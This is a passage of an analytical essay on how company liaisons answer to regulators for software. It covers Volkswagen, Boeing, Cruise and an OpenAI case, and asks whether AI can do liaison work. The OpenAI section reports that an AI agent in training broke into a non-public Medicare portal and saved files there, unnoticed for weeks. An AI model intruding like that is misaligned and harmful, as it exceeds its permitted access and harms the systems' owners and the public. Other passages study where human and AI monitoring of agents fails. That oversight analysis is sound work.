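The second row shows how much the lender's liaison could read in her fifteen working days if she did nothing but read for eight hours a day. If she recognises half the failures, she has about an even chance of finding one. To bring that chance back to 95 percent, she would need 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks.

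If she reviews 300 records and finds no failures, she can reasonably claim at most that the failure rate is probably below one in 100, and only if she would have recognised a failure. Even if one record in 100 showed a failure, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5 percent of the time.

Few companies will know how many failures their liaison recognises, but they could measure it. Airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener spots them. The EDPS checklist suggests similar planted anomalies for people who oversee automated decisions. A company that planted anomalies in its logs would know whether the third or fourth column of the table applies to it.

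Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each left one record, reading them all at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours. That is more than a year's work for one person, and by then the agents would have produced many more. The EDPS checklist gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate. At that rate, reading the 3,000 sampled records would take 250 hours, and they would cover only the agents running at one moment. Laux thinks nobody can meaningfully oversee agents at their speed without AI tools, but a liaison who used such tools would have to answer for them too.

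### Testing the controls instead

A liaison could reply that she doesn't need to read all this, just as a financial auditor doesn't read every invoice. The auditor checks that the company's controls work, for example that nobody can both enter a payment and approve it, and then reads a sample of invoices to see whether they are consistent with those controls. If the block on late calls worked, the lender's liaison could vouch for a million calls after examining that control and a few hundred records.

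This is a good reply, and probably how most liaisons will have to work. But it holds only if somebody has tested the right thing, and the lender's monthly test never covered the retries. The system must also stay the same between tests. An engineer can change an agent's settings in an afternoon, whereas an accounting department rarely changes its payment rules. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should re-evaluate their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make the overseers' training obsolete. The lender would need to repeat its test after every change to the agent, and the liaison would need to hear about the changes.

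The logs must be complete too, and the agent must not be able to edit them. Even then, a control works only against failures that somebody has thought of. For example, a block on calls outside permitted hours can't show that the agent has started calling debtors' employers.

Financial auditors can also tolerate small errors, since they are looking for mistakes large enough to matter. Sampling can show that errors are rare, but it can easily miss a single event that is serious on its own. If one agent in 30,000 breaks into a government system, a random sample of 3,000 has a 10 percent chance of including it. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high, and a liaison could start with the agents that can reach outside systems, if the company knows which ones those are.

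## Four cases in which people answered for software to the authorities

Volkswagen, Boeing, the driverless car company Cruise and OpenAI have had to explain to public authorities what their software did, and each time the authorities learned something important late. The people who spoke for these companies differed in what they knew and how much they could change. Courts and investigators have examined the Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise cases closely, while most of the facts about OpenAI's case come from OpenAI.

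### Volkswagen

Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 500,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during a test but much less on the road, where they could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt* (Dinsmore, 2016) sets out the FBI's account of the scheme.

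From 2012 until February 2015, Schmidt worked as a liaison, running the Volkswagen office in Michigan that dealt with the US Environmental Protection Agency and the California Air Resources Board (CARB). In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that two Volkswagen models polluted far more on the road than in tests. CARB questioned the company about this for more than a year, and a group of Volkswagen engineers prepared answers that left out the software.

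In July 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models. Volkswagen had already promoted Schmidt to a job at its German headquarters. On 27 July he and a colleague briefed senior managers on the cheating. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Pleads Guilty* reports that he admitted management then told him to see a senior CARB official and get the cars approved without mentioning the cheating. He knew the official from his time in Michigan, ProPublica reports, and by his own account at least four senior managers approved what he was going to say. Firstpost describes a letter to the judge in which he wrote that a high-ranking lawyer had also agreed to the script. He met the official on 5 August, phoned a second official two days later, and blamed "irregularities" and "abnormalities".

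What he knew before that summer is less clear. He admitted only that he learned about the software in the summer of 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. But in late 2013 he had seen a presentation about similar software at Audi, another of the group's brands, and asked for a reference to "us" to be removed from its cover page. When he heard about the West Virginia results in April 2014, he wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." By August 2015 he knew the real explanation but was giving CARB other explanations.

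Schmidt couldn't remove the software from half a million cars, but he could have refused to follow the script. An engineer in engine development did so on 19 August. Against his managers' instructions, he told CARB that the cars treated their exhaust differently in tests and on the road. Two days earlier, Schmidt had written that a manager wanted this engineer kept away from the meeting so that he wouldn't have to lie knowingly. Some managers apparently preferred to send people who would keep to the script. Schmidt was probably more useful for this because he knew the official, since a company can use the trust its liaison has earned through honesty to deceive a regulator.

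He had all the facts he needed, but some of the company's lawyers did not. In August 2015 Volkswagen asked an outside law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, about its possible liability. The firm replied in a memo that it knew of no facts suggesting a criminal case. ProPublica infers from the memo that nobody had told the firm about the years of false statements to regulators. A liaison who relied on that memo would have been wrong in good faith. Later that month an in-house lawyer told employees that from 1 September they could no longer destroy relevant documents. About 40 engineers took this as a hint to start deleting them at once.

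On 6 December 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced Schmidt to seven years in prison and fined him $400,000, the most that his plea deal allowed (Davies, 2017, *A Volkswagen Executive Got a 7-Year Sentence*). The judge wanted other company officials to see that following illegal orders is no defence. Schmidt later obtained early release in Germany (Infobae, 2021). Another engineer, James Liang, got 40 months. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the engineer who had told CARB the truth, in return for his cooperation.

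Volkswagen itself agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. It had dismissed six people, suspended eight and disciplined three, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. The German cases against managers took much longer. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and executives of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison, DW reported. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive at the time of the July meeting, has denied that he knew the cause of the problem before September 2015.

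CARB learned the truth much later because it depended on Volkswagen's employees to explain the software. Schmidt's conversations account for only the last two weeks of the delay; other employees had been misleading CARB for more than a year. CARB might have waited even longer if it had been unable to refuse approval for the new cars.

### Boeing

The Boeing 737 MAX has flight-control software called MCAS, which can push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MAX planes crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor had set off MCAS.

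Mark Forkner was the chief technical pilot for the 737 Max while Boeing was developing it. He flew only simulators and was neither a test pilot nor an engineer, according to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*. He led the team that dealt with the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training pilots need. He asked the group to leave the MCAS software out of the training, since Boeing intended it to act only outside normal flight. In March 2016 Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to lower speeds, which are common around take-off and landing. The FAA group's July 2017 report didn't mention MCAS, so US airlines left it out of their manuals.

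In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Forkner for deceiving the FAA and defrauding airlines. He faced two charges of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The judge dismissed the aircraft parts charges before trial because software was not a "part" under the statute, according to *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022) by Forkner's lawyers, Gerger Hennessy Martin.

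The wire fraud charges depended on what Forkner knew. In November 2016, MCAS seemed to activate at low speed while he was in a simulator. According to JD Supra, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because "no one told us that was the case". David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that he confirmed the change when Forkner later phoned him to ask about low speeds.

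Forkner's lawyers pointed out that nobody had a record of this call. They also showed that Boeing's engineers had kept sending his team a document that didn't include the change. A Boeing test pilot testified that the episode in the simulator was a malfunction, which Forkner had reported at the time. On 23 March 2022 the jury acquitted him after less than two hours.

The acquittal means that prosecutors didn't prove their case, but it doesn't settle which account is right. Forkner was either misinformed, as the defence argued, or knew about the change and didn't pass it on, as Loffing's recollection suggests. Stacey Klein, his counterpart at the FAA, went further and said he lied. She testified that he had repeatedly told her that pilots would never encounter the conditions in which MCAS activates.

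A written question to the engineers in November 2016 could have prevented much of this uncertainty. But Forkner's chat messages were central to the prosecution, and the lack of any record of the phone call helped him. Other liaisons who mainly want to stay out of court might therefore conclude that it is safer to phone, even though a regulator who later wants to know what happened needs a written record.

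Forkner had no say over how MCAS worked. He did recommend to the FAA what the manuals should contain, so he could have asked it to put MCAS back in them. That might have helped pilots recognise what the plane was doing, but it wouldn't have stopped one faulty sensor from activating the software. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer, called him "a scapegoat", though he also thought Forkner was "certainly not innocent". Forkner is probably the closest of anyone here to being in Elish's moral crumple zone.

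He was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged over the crashes. In January 2021 the company had reached an agreement with the Justice Department that included a criminal fine of $244 million and cleared its senior management. But Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed senior leaders for a "culture of concealment" (*Chair DeFazio Statement on Federal Indictment*, 2021).

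The FAA's training group learned about the change after the crash in Indonesia, 31 months after Boeing's engineers made it. Forkner's lawyers claim that the FAA knew all along. Both could be true, because the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment explains that separate FAA groups with different staff judged whether the plane was safe to fly and how to train its pilots. A company's official contact can fail to get information from one department to another within the regulator, as well as within the company.

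Other people at Boeing knew about the change, but none of them told the FAA why it mattered. They may have assumed that Forkner had. When a company names one person to deal with the regulator, its engineers know who to tell, but they may also think that informing the regulator is not their job.

### Cruise

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. Cruise explained that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

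The next day Cruise staff met officials from several agencies, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. They played a video of the accident and relied on it to show the officials everything that had happened, but in some meetings a bad internet connection interrupted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it by then.

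These findings come from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. Quinn Emanuel criticised executives for an adversarial approach to regulators (Welch, 2024, *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*). It called the reliance on the video "a fundamentally flawed approach" (quoted in Davina News, *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*). But the title of SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) suggests that the firm didn't think Cruise had set out to deceive anybody.

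Cruise paid for that report. In November 2024 it accepted a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted that it had given NHTSA a false written report, which left out the dragging, to influence the agency's investigation. That is worse than keeping quiet, which may be all that the staff who played the video did.

The people in the meetings had the facts, and although they couldn't change what the car had done, they could have described it in one sentence. Playing the video looked like complete openness, and it might have been enough if everyone had seen all of it and known what to look for. The lender's liaison could make the same mistake by sending a regulator 900 phone records without mentioning that they show retries.

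The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the company had not disclosed certain details in the first meetings, according to Self Drive News. The DMV said it had seen the video only up to the first stop, heard about the second movement from another agency, and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A delay of up to eleven days is short compared with Boeing's or Volkswagen's, but the rest of the fleet was presumably driving with the same software meanwhile.

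Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine other executives the next month. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. The fines were small for a subsidiary of GM, and losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's agent got into the non-public part of the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent also saved files there, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' medical records. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed for almost eight weeks. The Straits Times reported that staff came across the intrusion in August while reviewing training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face.

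At Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise, someone in the company knew what the software was doing long before the regulator did, so an official could have found out by questioning the right employee. At OpenAI in July 2026, perhaps no employee knew, so an official could have interviewed everyone in the company under oath without hearing about Medicare, even though the evidence was presumably in the agent's logs.

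After its security team learned of the breach, OpenAI waited about four more weeks before telling anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee on 6 October that the response was "not good enough". KBC reported his explanation that staff had wanted more facts, had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That would explain the email to an address for tip-offs. A liaison whose job was to know what to tell which officials might have phoned the right department in August, but only if the security team had told her about the breach.

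The delay was silence rather than a lie, but the email's statement that there was no evidence that anyone had accessed credentials is harder to classify. If the security team hadn't yet found that evidence, the people who sent the email were misinformed. If it had, somebody let a false statement go out.

Kwon relied on other people, and partly on software, for almost everything he told the committee. Information Age reported that OpenAI was using its own models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. When Kwon said that OpenAI knew of no further incidents involving Australian websites, he was vouching for a search he couldn't have checked himself. He added that the company might still find more.

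By October, Kwon could do nothing about the intrusion. Nobody could have stopped the agent in June either, because nobody was watching it closely enough. Kwon says that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if one misuses the internet.

At the time of the hearing, no authority had punished OpenAI. The Australian government had set up a task force to investigate, and was considering whether the company had broken Australian law and whether to make it compulsory to report such incidents.

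Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI's staff therefore told Services Australia about the breach sooner than the agency would have found out alone, but about a month later than they could have. This is the only one of the four cases in which the authority learned about the problem because the company chose to report it.

### What the person in the middle changed

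| Company | What its representative knew | How the authority learned the truth | Delay | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The real cause, by August 2015 | An engineer disobeyed his managers | 17 months from the first road test results | Prison for Schmidt, Liang and two managers in Germany, and a fine for the company |
| Boeing | Disputed | The FAA looked into MCAS after a crash | 31 months from the change to MCAS | A fine for the company, while a jury acquitted Forkner |
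| Cruise | That the car had dragged the pedestrian | Another agency told the DMV, by the DMV's account | Up to 11 days from the accident | Fines and a suspension for the company, and dismissals |
| OpenAI | What colleagues and software had found | OpenAI sent an email | 12 weeks from the intrusion, 4 of them after staff found it | None by 6 October 2026 |

Direct access to the company's records would probably have helped the authorities in the Cruise case, because an official with the complete video and time to watch it would have seen the dragging. It is less clear whether access would have helped in OpenAI's case. The evidence existed from 18 June, but Services Australia would have had to know there was something to look for in an American company's logs.

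At Boeing, if the defence was right, the FAA could have read the same engineering document as Forkner and made the same mistake. To avoid that, it would have needed a list of changes to the software or a way to test the software itself. West Virginia's researchers tested Volkswagen's cars on the road in a similar way, and no liaison could explain away the results.

But CARB couldn't learn from those results why the cars polluted so much. It needed someone at Volkswagen to explain, and an engineer did. Schmidt and the engineer who told the truth both had access to the facts and understood them, so the difference between them was mainly independence, in the sense used in the four conditions for a truthful answer. The engineer had no more formal independence than Schmidt, but he disobeyed. A company can't plan for such disobedience, but it can avoid punishing it, and a regulator can help by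 treating people who correct the record far better than people who don't.

### Lying, being misinformed and staying silent

These failures all leave the regulator with a false picture, but they need different remedies. A person who lies says something they know is false, or uses true statements to make the listener believe something false. A misinformed person believes what they say. A person who stays silent knows something important and doesn't mention it.

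Schmidt might have been honest if his boss hadn't needed the cars approved, or if he had had a realistic fear of prison before August 2015. More access to records would not have helped. By his lawyers' account, Forkner didn't know that he was wrong. If so, fear would have been useless, and he needed the engineers to tell him whenever they changed MCAS and to update the document they sent him. If a company responds to a case like his by threatening its liaisons with harsher penalties, the liaisons will probably write more cautiously without knowing any more.

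Silence is the hardest to deal with, because it can come from bad intentions or from a sincere belief that the other side already knows. The staff who played Cruise's video could tell themselves they had shown the officials everything, and OpenAI's security team could tell itself it would write once it understood more. A rule that requires notice within a fixed time removes those excuses. Kwon welcomed such a rule partly because it would set "clear expectations".

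Regulators can also make silence harder by asking narrower questions. CARB's questions to Volkswagen grew more specific, which left less room for vague answers. If a DMV official had asked whether the car moved again after it stopped, Cruise's staff would have had to describe the dragging or lie. This works only if the official suspects something, and when an AI agent has done something nobody asked for, the official may not know what to suspect.

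A regulator can seldom tell these failures apart as they happen. In August 2015, Schmidt's talk of irregularities may have sounded much like an honest engineer's confusion. Prosecutors had years to build a case against Forkner, with chat messages and testimony from a senior engineer, but couldn't convince a jury that he had lied. A regulator might therefore do better to check important answers against a second source than to try to judge whether the person giving them is honest.

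### What four failures can show

These four cases show that a company can send a well-informed liaison to deceive a regulator, that an official contact can be the last to hear about a change, and that staff can show a regulator the evidence without conveying what is in it. They don't show how often any of this happens, since each was included because something went wrong.

These cases also can't show how often liaisons mislead regulators without getting caught. Volkswagen's deception lasted for years and came out only because outside researchers happened to test its cars on the road. OpenAI's intrusion might have stayed secret if the company had kept quiet. Other liaisons may have given false answers that satisfied everybody, and those would have attracted as little attention as the many true ones.

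Evidence of ordinary success is scarce, partly because newspapers don't report it when a regulator gets a good answer and closes the file. The OpenAI case contains one small example. About a week before the hearing, the company told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to Kwon. That is much faster than four weeks, but it is OpenAI's own account of a single warning, and the speed may owe more to the new alarm than to the people who passed the warning on. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but that number doesn't show how quickly it did so or whether the warnings were accurate.

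A regulator could get a better estimate by randomly sampling the answers it has accepted over the past few years and comparing them with the companies' raw records. The sample would have to include companies that nobody suspects. This would count both honest answers and undetected false ones, but it would work only where the companies had kept the records.

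## Whether the work can be handed to machines

Software in Oliver Schmidt's job at Volkswagen would have had no career to protect, though it would probably have followed the company's script too. Software in Mark Forkner's job at Boeing could have read about every change to MCAS on the day the engineers made it. If machines can do a liaison's work at least as well as people can, companies may employ liaisons only until the machines are ready. The argument for this has four premises:

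1. AI can gather evidence, watch controls and draft replies.
2. A person who checks this work adds less than she costs.
3. Regulators and auditors will use AI too, so questions and answers can pass between machines.
4. Competition pushes firms to drop what adds no value.

If all four are true, the job disappears wherever the law doesn't require a person to do it. But they may become true at different times for different kinds of work. A company might let software answer customers' routine questionnaires years before it lets software write to a regulator about a fatal accident.

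### Drafting a reply and finding out what happened

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the OpenAI test that comes closest to measuring how well AI does a liaison's work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers, lawyers, and accountants and auditors. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experts in the same occupation then compare an AI model's version with a professional's without being told which is which.

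The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6 percent of the time. A few months later Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, discussed a win rate of 70.9 percent.

Newer results are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has adapted GDPval to rank models against each other, which doesn't show how they compare with people. In September 2026 it rated OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo is a rating system from chess, and on its usual scale that gap means the newer model would win about 44 percent of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task and its predecessor took 45, so Astra may have rated lower because it did less work. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but a company can't assume that each new one writes better reports than the last.

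These overall scores don't show how well AI does a compliance officer's job. The public part of GDPval has only five tasks per occupation, so a separate score for compliance officers would be based on very little evidence. GDPval also lists them under government, the sector where most of them work in the United States. Many are inspectors, and their tasks may be closer to a regulator's work than to a liaison's.

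GDPval's biggest gap for this purpose is that it hardly tests finding things out. Each request contains all the context, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that involve communication between people, a company's own software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Most of the difficulty for the lender's liaison was in gathering the phone records, the code for the retry function and the second agent's logs. In a GDPval task, she would have had all of these from the start and only needed to write the letter.

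Patwardhan and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with less detailed requests. They cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, removing details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models can handle much longer investigations. Astra scored about 90 Elo points above its predecessor on an Artificial Analysis test that simulates projects lasting several weeks and involving thousands of files. But in another test, of reasoning over professional documents, Astra met every criterion on only 31 percent of attempts. Requiring every criterion to be met is harsh for most office work but reasonable for a letter to a regulator, which can mislead if it is wrong on a single point.

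Software may already be better than the lender's liaison at some parts of finding out how the agent works. A model that read all of the agent's code might have noticed that retries skip the block on late calls, even if nobody asked the right question. But Astra scored 62 percent on a test of questions about how software works, so it might have missed this.

No model can read logs that the lender has deleted, or a supplier's logs that the lender has no right to see. If a manager agreed to the retries in a conversation and nobody took notes, the only way to learn about it is to ask him. Software can send him the question, but he may be even more careful with a machine that stores every word than with a colleague. He might also be franker, since a colleague could gossip. Nobody seems to have measured whether managers are franker with software or with colleagues.

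The task of monitoring controls suits software better. The lender's compliance staff test the block once a month, but software could test it every hour and whenever an engineer changed the agent. It could also read every log entry, while a person has time only for a sample. But the lender's test was flawed, so it would have passed every time even if software had run it hourly.

The first premise looks largely true for drafting from known facts and monitoring well-designed controls. It is only partly true for finding out what happened, though it is becoming more so.

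### What a second look is worth

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what checking costs. In their simplest arrangement, a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time for the review, w is the chance that the model's version is good enough, and H is the time the professional needs to do the task alone. On average, R was 109 minutes and H was 404 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39 percent, which gives 360 minutes, so the arrangement saved only about a tenth of the professional's time.

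If w rises to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the total falls to 154 minutes, 109 of them spent on review. As the model improves, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so a manager who wants to save money will look for savings in the reviewer's work first.

The formula leaves out what the check is for. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes. A simple way to include them is to say that a review is worth its cost if

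q × c × L > R

where q is the share of drafts that contain a serious error, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss from sending the draft anyway, and R is now the cost of the review in money. Patwardhan and colleagues put that cost at $86 on average. The table shows how large the loss must be before the review pays for itself.

| Drafts with a serious error | If she catches every error | If she catches half | If she catches one in ten |
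|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $4,300 | $8,600 | $43,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $86,000 | $172,000 | $860,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $8.6 million | $17.2 million | $86 million |

The first row roughly matches GPT-5's performance in 2025. It lost about six comparisons in ten, and experts rated about 3 percent of its losing versions as catastrophic, for example because they would have insulted a customer or recommended fraud. That is about one task in 50, which was frequent enough that it made sense to check almost everything.

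If one draft in 1,000 contains a serious error and a reviewer catches half of those errors, a review saves money only if an error would cost more than $172,000. A misleading reply to the EU's AI Office could easily cost that much, but a wrong answer in a customer's questionnaire usually wouldn't. The threshold is higher for reviewers who are paid more. At the lowest salary OpenAI advertised for its compliance lawyer, 109 minutes of the lawyer's time would cost nearly $290, more than three times the figure in the table.

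The second premise is therefore false for important letters now, but it may become true for most others. That would happen sooner if the reviewer stopped paying attention, because the table depends as much on how many errors she catches as on how many the model makes.

A company could also have a second AI system check the first, for a few dollars or less. The main objection is that the checker may share the first system's faults. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader on GPT-5 to compare pieces of work as their experts did. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, not far below the 71 percent rate at which they agreed with each other. But it agreed with them less when it judged work by the stronger OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. Part of the drop may not be favouritism, since the experts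 also disagreed more with each other about the stronger models, whose work was harder to tell from a person's.

A mediocre human checker can be more useful than a second good machine, because the two machines may share the same faults. Suppose an AI checker catches 90 errors out of 100. A copy of it may well miss the same ten. A person who catches only half of all errors would still find about five of those ten if her blind spots were unrelated to the machine's. But if she works from the machine's summary of the logs, she may miss all ten too. She adds most when she checks the original records or speaks to the people involved.

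A company could get some of the same benefit from a checker based on another developer's model, which would probably have somewhat different blind spots. The company would find it hard to know in advance how different they are, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

Automated monitors also need to detect when they lack the information to answer. In Artificial Analysis's tests of factual knowledge, when GPT-6 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 51 percent of the time instead of declining to answer, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. That is a big improvement in one generation, but a monitor that does this could still report a cause for the March calls when it should report that the logs are gone.

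### Machines on both sides of the correspondence

Regulators may soon use machines to question firms. In the UK, the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the regulator, to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (2026) drew on 140 written submissions, a survey of about 5,000 consumers, and meetings with firms, technology companies, academics and consumer groups.

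Mills describes five levels of autonomy and names each after the role left to the human. At his first level, an "operator" is anyone who uses AI as a tool, which is not what the word means in the rest of this text. The examples below are his and illustrate how risk and compliance work could change.

| Level | The human's role | What AI might do in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Uses AI on demand | Summarise a file of checks on a customer's identity |
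| 2. Collaborator | Plans and acts together with AI | Help to draft an overview of coming regulation |
| 3. Consultant | Gives guidance while AI leads | Sort alerts and propose which ones to escalate |
| 4. Approver | Authorises what AI has prepared | Investigate suspicious activity and draft the report, or prepare regulatory returns for a senior manager to sign |
| 5. Observer | Monitors the results | Pursue investigations within set limits and adapt its methods |

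Most early uses of AI in retail finance are at the first two levels. Mills expects that by 2030 leading firms will have AI in almost every part of their business, including compliance, and that people will move from doing tasks towards approving and observing them. He doesn't predict that all work will reach the fifth level, full autonomy, which he thinks is unlikely to be compatible with current regulation or acceptable to the British public.

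Mills regards human oversight as important, but "not a simple safeguard". It weakens when reviewers have too much to read, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. He therefore expects that by 2030 firms will have to specify what the reviewer should do, what she sees, when she can intervene and how the firm records her objections, rather than just say that somebody is in the loop. He also expects firms to need compliance specialists who can challenge work done by AI, which suggests he thinks their job will change rather than disappear.

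He thinks the Senior Managers Regime works well at the first three levels. At the fourth, the system becomes harder to oversee, and at the fifth a manager may struggle to show that she had meaningful control. No firm that responded wanted to change the principle that senior managers are accountable. But even when no person made the individual decisions, someone has to reconstruct them when the FCA asks. More automation could therefore make a liaison's work harder before it makes her unnecessary.

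The sixth of Mills's seven recommendations is that the FCA build an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model". At present a firm works out what a rule requires, collects evidence and sends it in, and a supervisor reads it and decides whether to ask for more. Under the proposal, AI agents at the FCA would do much of the supervisor's part. They would sort what firms submit, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations, draft requests for information and keep a log of open issues. They would also look across firms for patterns that no single firm could notice, such as a rise in the same complaint.

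Mills also wants the FCA to prepare for its agents to communicate directly with firms' agents. This would require ways to establish an agent's identity and permissions, record the exchanges and escalate problems to people. He is unsure whether it can work on a large scale unless machines can reliably read firms' data, and says the FCA may have to proceed case by case. Large firms could start sooner, while small ones might need more time or simpler arrangements.

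Mills recommends that the FCA develop its AI to the consultant and approver levels, but not to the observer level. Human supervisors would keep the important decisions and most of the contact with firms.

The FCA's board still had to decide which of these recommendations, if any, to adopt, according to the law-firm note on Mondaq. But regulators already automate parts of their work. When the report came out, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said in an FCA press release that the regulator's own use of AI was making it "more efficient and effective". The European Central Bank has software that reads the questionnaires banks submit about proposed board members, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission uses software to look for suspicious patterns in trading data. Such tools mostly sort material for people to examine, which is very different from questioning a company about a particular failure.

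Suppose, however, that the regulator in the lender's case had the kind of agent Mills describes. The regulator's agent requests the number of calls the lender's collections agent made after 8 p.m., and within seconds the lender's software returns a count of 900 attempts. The regulator's agent then requests the reasons and receives the logs for May, with a note that the earlier ones no longer exist. In those logs, most late calls followed an unanswered one, so it requests information about retries. This exchange took the liaison and the case officer weeks, and the machines might finish it in an afternoon.

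The regulator might not need to ask. Mills wants the FCA to rely less on periodic reports and more on a continuous flow of data from firms. If the lender's phone system had reported every late call automatically, the regulator could have noticed the problem in March, and the lender might have received no letter in June. Automatic reporting threatens the liaison's job more than software that writes letters does, because it removes the need for some of the letters. It would also have left the managers less time to decide what to count as a call.

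Automated supervision could also create work for liaisons. A human case officer asks only as many questions as he has time to read the answers to, but an agent may send the lender hundreds of requests about patterns that turn out to mean nothing. Software would answer most of these requests, but some would need a person to confirm that the pattern is real and has an unusual explanation. Mills raises a related concern, that closer monitoring could discourage firms from taking sensible risks unless the FCA sets careful thresholds.

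The lender's software and the regulator's may also make the same mistake. Firms told Mills that they depended on a core group of American models, and he warns that firms which share models may behave in similar ways. The lender and the regulator could easily use the same model. If the lender's software treats a "pass" recorded at 7.50 p.m. as valid for a call at midnight, the regulator's may do the same and miss the error. The regulator could reduce this risk by using a different model or by testing the agent itself.

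The third premise therefore seems likely to come true for routine questions. For serious ones, Mills would have a human supervisor decide what to do, and the supervisor will probably want to speak to a human at the firm. She may prefer the responsible senior manager or the engineer who knows how the agent works to a liaison, especially if software has already collected the documents that a liaison used to bring.

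### Fewer liaisons covering more systems

Even if software does most of a liaison's work, a firm may still need somebody for the rest. Suppose a typical request takes the lender's liaison 30 hours, of which she spends 18 gathering records and writing drafts, and 12 working out what the regulator wants, questioning colleagues and arguing with the lawyers. If software does the gathering and drafting without taking any of her time, she can handle 2.5 times as many requests. In general, if software takes over a share *a* of her time, she can handle 1/(1 − *a*) times as many, which is ten times as many when the share is 90 percent.

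The number of liaisons depends on whether requests grow faster than the number each liaison can handle. At a lender with two AI agents they probably won't, and a department of five liaisons might shrink to one or two. At an AI company with tens of thousands of agents, and regulators who are only beginning to ask about them, requests could well grow faster for some years. Most firms seem more likely to have fewer liaisons covering more systems than to have none, because the job disappears entirely only if software also takes over the questions and the arguments.

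A small firm might pay an outside company instead of having its own liaison. The company's software would prepare replies for 50 lenders, and its one expert would review the difficult cases. This arrangement has a partial precedent in EU law, which already allows companies to act as authorised representatives for foreign AI providers. The expert would see problems that recur across lenders, which a single lender's liaison could not. But she would know much less about each lender, and might never learn that one of them had a second agent.

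The fourth premise is that competition reveals which people add value. It does this badly when the work consists of preventing mistakes. The budget shows the liaison's salary every month but not the harm avoided when she stops a misleading letter. A lender that dismisses her will look more efficient than its competitors until something goes wrong. That may take years, and the manager who saved the money may have another job by then. Competition could therefore remove liaisons who are worth far more than they cost.

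A liaison who adds nothing may still keep her post if customers or insurers ask for a named person. She would then hold a nominal role, in which machines do the work and she no longer affects the result. Managers who save money on liaisons may spend it elsewhere in compliance. Many of the firms that responded to Mills expected AI to reduce some costs but require new spending on governance and assurance.

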